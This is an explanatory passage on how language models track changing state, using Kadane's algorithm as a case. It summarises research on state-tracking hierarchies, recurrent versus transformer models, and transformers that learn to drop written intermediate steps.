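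The position of the question also matters in a test of Kadane's algorithm. If a prompt gives the array before the task, the model processes the entries before any instruction that calls for current sums. A researcher who wants to decode c(t) at the t-th entry should state the task first.

### How hard is Kadane's state to track?

Transformers seem to need training data that frequently shows the correct state. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) used records of Python sessions in which commands reshuffle five items and the program only occasionally prints the result. A transformer with 280 million parameters didn't learn to track the order. DeltaNet, a recurrent language model of the same size, tracked it perfectly, even in longer sessions, provided its update rule was flexible enough. In a trained recurrent model, state predictions got worse only when the strength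 of one particular head was changed, so the state seems to depend on that head. Li and colleagues' transformers did learn to track five objects, but their training supplied the correct order after every reshuffle.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such tasks into four levels:

1. Variables that never change once they have a value.
2. Variables that can change, but where repeating the same inputs eventually stops changing the state. The technical name is "aperiodic".
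3. Some tasks in which the state can cycle, such as parity, where repeated ones produce odd, even, odd, even without end.
4. All tasks with finitely many states, including reshuffles of five objects.

In November 2026, none of the pretrained models tested, including the closed frontier models, could reliably solve the third level.

Kadane's algorithm belongs to the second level if its sums are capped. For any given entry, a larger current sum never produces a smaller next sum, so repeating a block of entries can't make the sums cycle through different values. The failures at the third level therefore don't show that current models would fail on Kadane's algorithm. Success on long arrays isn't guaranteed either, because the benchmark paper also proves that some second-level tasks fall outside the class of tasks that researchers expect transformers to handle on longer inputs.

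### When the written steps disappear

Tsilivis and colleagues studied transformers that gradually stopped writing out running totals modulo n. They asked whether the transformers then compute the missing steps in successive layers or use a shallower computation instead.

Wide networks did better than deep ones, and some single-layer networks succeeded, which suggests a shallower computation. The written steps were still essential for learning, since transformers trained only on final totals failed from the start.

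Another clue is that networks succeeded less often when n was prime (11 or 13) than when it was 14, 15 or 16. This would be strange if they still added one number at a time, because a single addition is about equally hard for each of these n. But a transformer can also split the problem up, for example by working out a total modulo 10 from the totals modulo 2 and modulo 5. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the number of layers needed for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The width needed grows with 2 + 5 = 7 when n is 10, but with 11 when n is the prime 11. They conjecture that this difference in width is why primes are harder.

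They also proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can drop its written steps entirely. Its task is to find the parity of certain input bits without being told which bits matter. Suppose the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1. At first, the network writes the parity after each bit: 1, 1, 0, 1. It gets each of these from the one before and the next bit. As training removes the written parities, the network learns to compute

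answer = σ(w(1)·x(1) + ... + w(d)·x(d)),

where σ gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. With a weight of 1 on each relevant bit and 0 on the rest, the total is 3, which is odd, so the answer is 1. The network now adds all the bits at once and never computes the parities in between. However, the researchers built σ into this network, while an ordinary transformer would have to learn it.

For ordinary transformers, the evidence is which networks succeeded, not states decoded at each layer, so some of them may still keep part of the sequence. Kadane's algorithm also can't be reduced to one sum of this kind, because the order of the entries matters. But order also matters when reshuffling three objects, and the same training worked there. A network could also solve Kadane's problem in a few layers by merging blocks of entries.

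Tsilivis and colleagues also trained transformers on examples with written steps of every length, so the same model could either answer directly or write everything out. The models did better on unusual inputs when they wrote the steps out. Training a model this way on Kadane's algorithm would let researchers compare the two modes using the same weights. If its direct answers went wrong on long stretches without a restart while its written sums stayed correct, it would probably be using a different method when it answered directly.
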